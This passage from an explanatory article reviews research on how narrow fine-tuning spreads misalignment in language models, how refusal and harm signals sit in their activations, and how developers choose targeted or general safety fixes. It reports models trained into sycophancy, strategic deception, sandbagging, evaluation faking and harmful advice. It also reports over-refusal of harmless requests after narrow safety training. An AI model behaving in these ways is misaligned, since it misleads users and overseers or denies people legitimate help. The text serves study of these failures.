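A fraud dataset full of requests for emails to customers could teach a model to refuse harmless requests for such emails. An intervention test should therefore include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in each category. If refusals rose only on the prompts that resemble fraud, that would mean the model had become too strict about fraud, whereas a rise in every category would indicate general strictness.

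### Narrow training that spreads misbehaviour

Bad behaviour can also spread from a narrow set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on wrong advice about medicine, cars, finance and other subjects.

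Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to instil one personality trait at a time. The Dark Triad is a group of three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers took standard questionnaires for each trait, filled in the most extreme answers and trained seven models on them. The Machiavellianism set had only 36 items. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, that measures all three traits. The average changes from the untrained models were:

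| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained, partly because the models started higher on it. Psychopathy rose more than the other two traits in all three versions. Training on one trait thus moved the other two about as much as the target. The choice of target also had a weaker effect, since Machiavellianism and narcissism each rose more in the version trained on that trait than in the other two.

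The effects extended to hypothetical decisions. Some moral dilemmas described harmful acts that both duty-based and utilitarian ethics reject. Untrained models endorsed 22% of these acts, compared with 40% for the narcissistic versions, 50% for the psychopathic ones and 54% for the Machiavellian ones. The narcissistic versions told the most self-serving lies, an average of 1.6 in three opportunities compared with 1.0 before training. These results come from short answers to questionnaires and scenarios, so they don't show how the models would treat real users.

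Uneven changes are easier to see in the dishonesty study by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct or severely wrong answers about code, mathematics or medicine, then measured five kinds of deception. The table gives the difference in deception rate, in percentage points, between the model trained on wrong answers and the one trained on correct answers in the same subject:

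| Kind of deception | Code | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +22 | +16 | +12 |
| Strategic deception | +11 | +10 | +9 |
| Sandbagging | −1 | −6 | +15 |
| Honesty evasion | −13 | +11 | +27 |
| Evaluation faking | 0 | −7 | −19 |
| All kinds | +2 | +7 | +12 |

Sycophancy and strategic deception rose in all three cases, while the other kinds rose in some and fell in others. Training on wrong code barely changed the overall rate because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Some of the decreases are probably noise. The rates for evaluation faking are consistent with about 16 test scenarios, in which case the 19-point fall after medical training would be a drop from four deceptive responses to one.

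Domingues and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. For each kind, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible, so a shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Training on bad answers produced an average shift of 0.23, compared with −0.02 for matched controls, most of which used the same prompts with good answers. The bad answers, rather than the extra training, therefore caused most of the misbehaviour.

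The eight shifts were closely related. One component explained 77.5% of their variance, and all eight kinds of misbehaviour loaded on it in the same direction. The effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for eigenvalues λ, was 1.63, where 1 would mean a single dimension and 8 eight unrelated dimensions of equal size. A second component was mainly deception, and a third was mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which changed least.

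This result is partly another comparison across models, which weakens it as evidence that misbehaviour spreads along one dimension. Before the analysis, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shifts. This removed the differences between kinds of training but left the differences between models, which were very large. One Ministral model had an average shift of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B had a shift of 0.001. The main component may largely separate models that training changes easily from models that it barely changes. Subtracting each model's average as well would show more clearly which behaviours change together within a model.

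Training datasets differ in which kinds of misbehaviour they increase. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong mathematics both scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Yet insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, and wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. A developer who checks only an overall score could easily miss a change of that size.

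Narrow training can also undo some of the damage. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.71. Retraining on correct answers to the same questions lowered it to 0.43, although none of those questions concerned the stereotypes, insults and crimes in the harmfulness test. Harmfulness fell most in the largest model, from 0.80 to 0.18. The smallest model, when trained on insecure code and then retrained on secure code, showed no reduction.

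Developers can sometimes avoid or limit emergent misalignment, however, without giving up the narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) links the misalignment to training for too long and reports that stopping early often avoids it while keeping most of the gain on the intended task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes mixing general safety examples into the narrow data.

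### Signals for refusal and harm inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the cause of such spreading in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Earlier work found a single direction in these activations that seemed to control refusal. If that direction alone controlled refusal, training on any one category would probably affect the others.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer. For each kind, they calculated the average difference in activations between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless prompts. The resulting directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. But strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the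 model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

This supports a shared mechanism, but the evidence is limited because strengthening a direction applies the same change to every request, so we would expect refusals to rise generally. Training can make more selective changes. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also found that category-specific components mostly affected the wording of refusals, but it describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to label its refusals by category and could then control refusals in several categories separately. A model may therefore lack separate controls after ordinary training but still be able to learn them.

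Recognising harm may be more category-specific than refusing. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts in 11 categories. They calculated a harm signal for each category and another for all categories together, then subtracted the shared part from each category's signal. They added what remained to a model's activations while it processed harmless instructions, and asked it whether the instructions could cause harm.

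For hate and adult content, the remaining signal often made harmless instructions seem harmful. The privacy signal had a smaller effect, and the fraud signal had little or none. The categories ranked similarly in all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. On this evidence, hate has its own harm signal, while a model may recognise fraud mostly through the general harm signal. But Park and colleagues scaled all the signals to the same strength, so their results don't show how much each one contributes in normal use.

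The same experiment shows that a model can judge a request harmful without refusing it. In a Qwen model, the signal for hate raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The signal for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar split after fine-tuning on harmless data. Of 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied with at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than before, even though their activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer of such a model would need to restore refusals, and training it to recognize fraud would probably be wasted effort.

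These findings may not hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models from different families. In two, refusal depended on signs of harm. In a third, it depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. The effects of the same fraud training could therefore spread to different categories in different models.

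### Choosing between a targeted and a general fix

Targeted fixes make the most sense when the failure has a specific cause. A model that reveals home addresses but handles other private information well may need a few hundred examples about addresses, and a mistranslated prompt needs only a better translation. If the category is separable in content, the developer can also use a filter outside the model, which leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. If the developer retrains the model, an intervention test should show a clear improvement in the target category, with little change in other categories or in refusals of harmless requests. Poorly covered categories are good candidates for extra data even when safety training transfers well, since transfer in the Mistral experiment was usually incomplete.

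A general fix makes more sense when many categories have worsened together, because fixing them one by one would treat a single problem as many. This can happen after narrow training on bad answers or when ordinary training weakens refusals. A general fix is also better when a category's subscore predicts new results no better than the total score does, because the developer then has no good evidence of a separate weakness to repair.

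A general fix doesn't have to increase refusals. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the training described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* maintained or improved safety in every category and made the safe responses more helpful. By contrast, the hypothetical fraud training targeted one category but mostly made the model stricter overall. The label on the training data therefore doesn't reliably indicate which kind of fix a developer has made.

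Some categories are dangerous enough to justify a targeted fix with side effects. A developer might accept more refusals of harmless chemistry questions to prevent help with chemical weapons, but would be less likely to accept extra refusals of harmless requests to prevent rude jokes. If the developer later tries to remove the extra refusals, they need to repeat the whole test. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it comply with more harmful ones.
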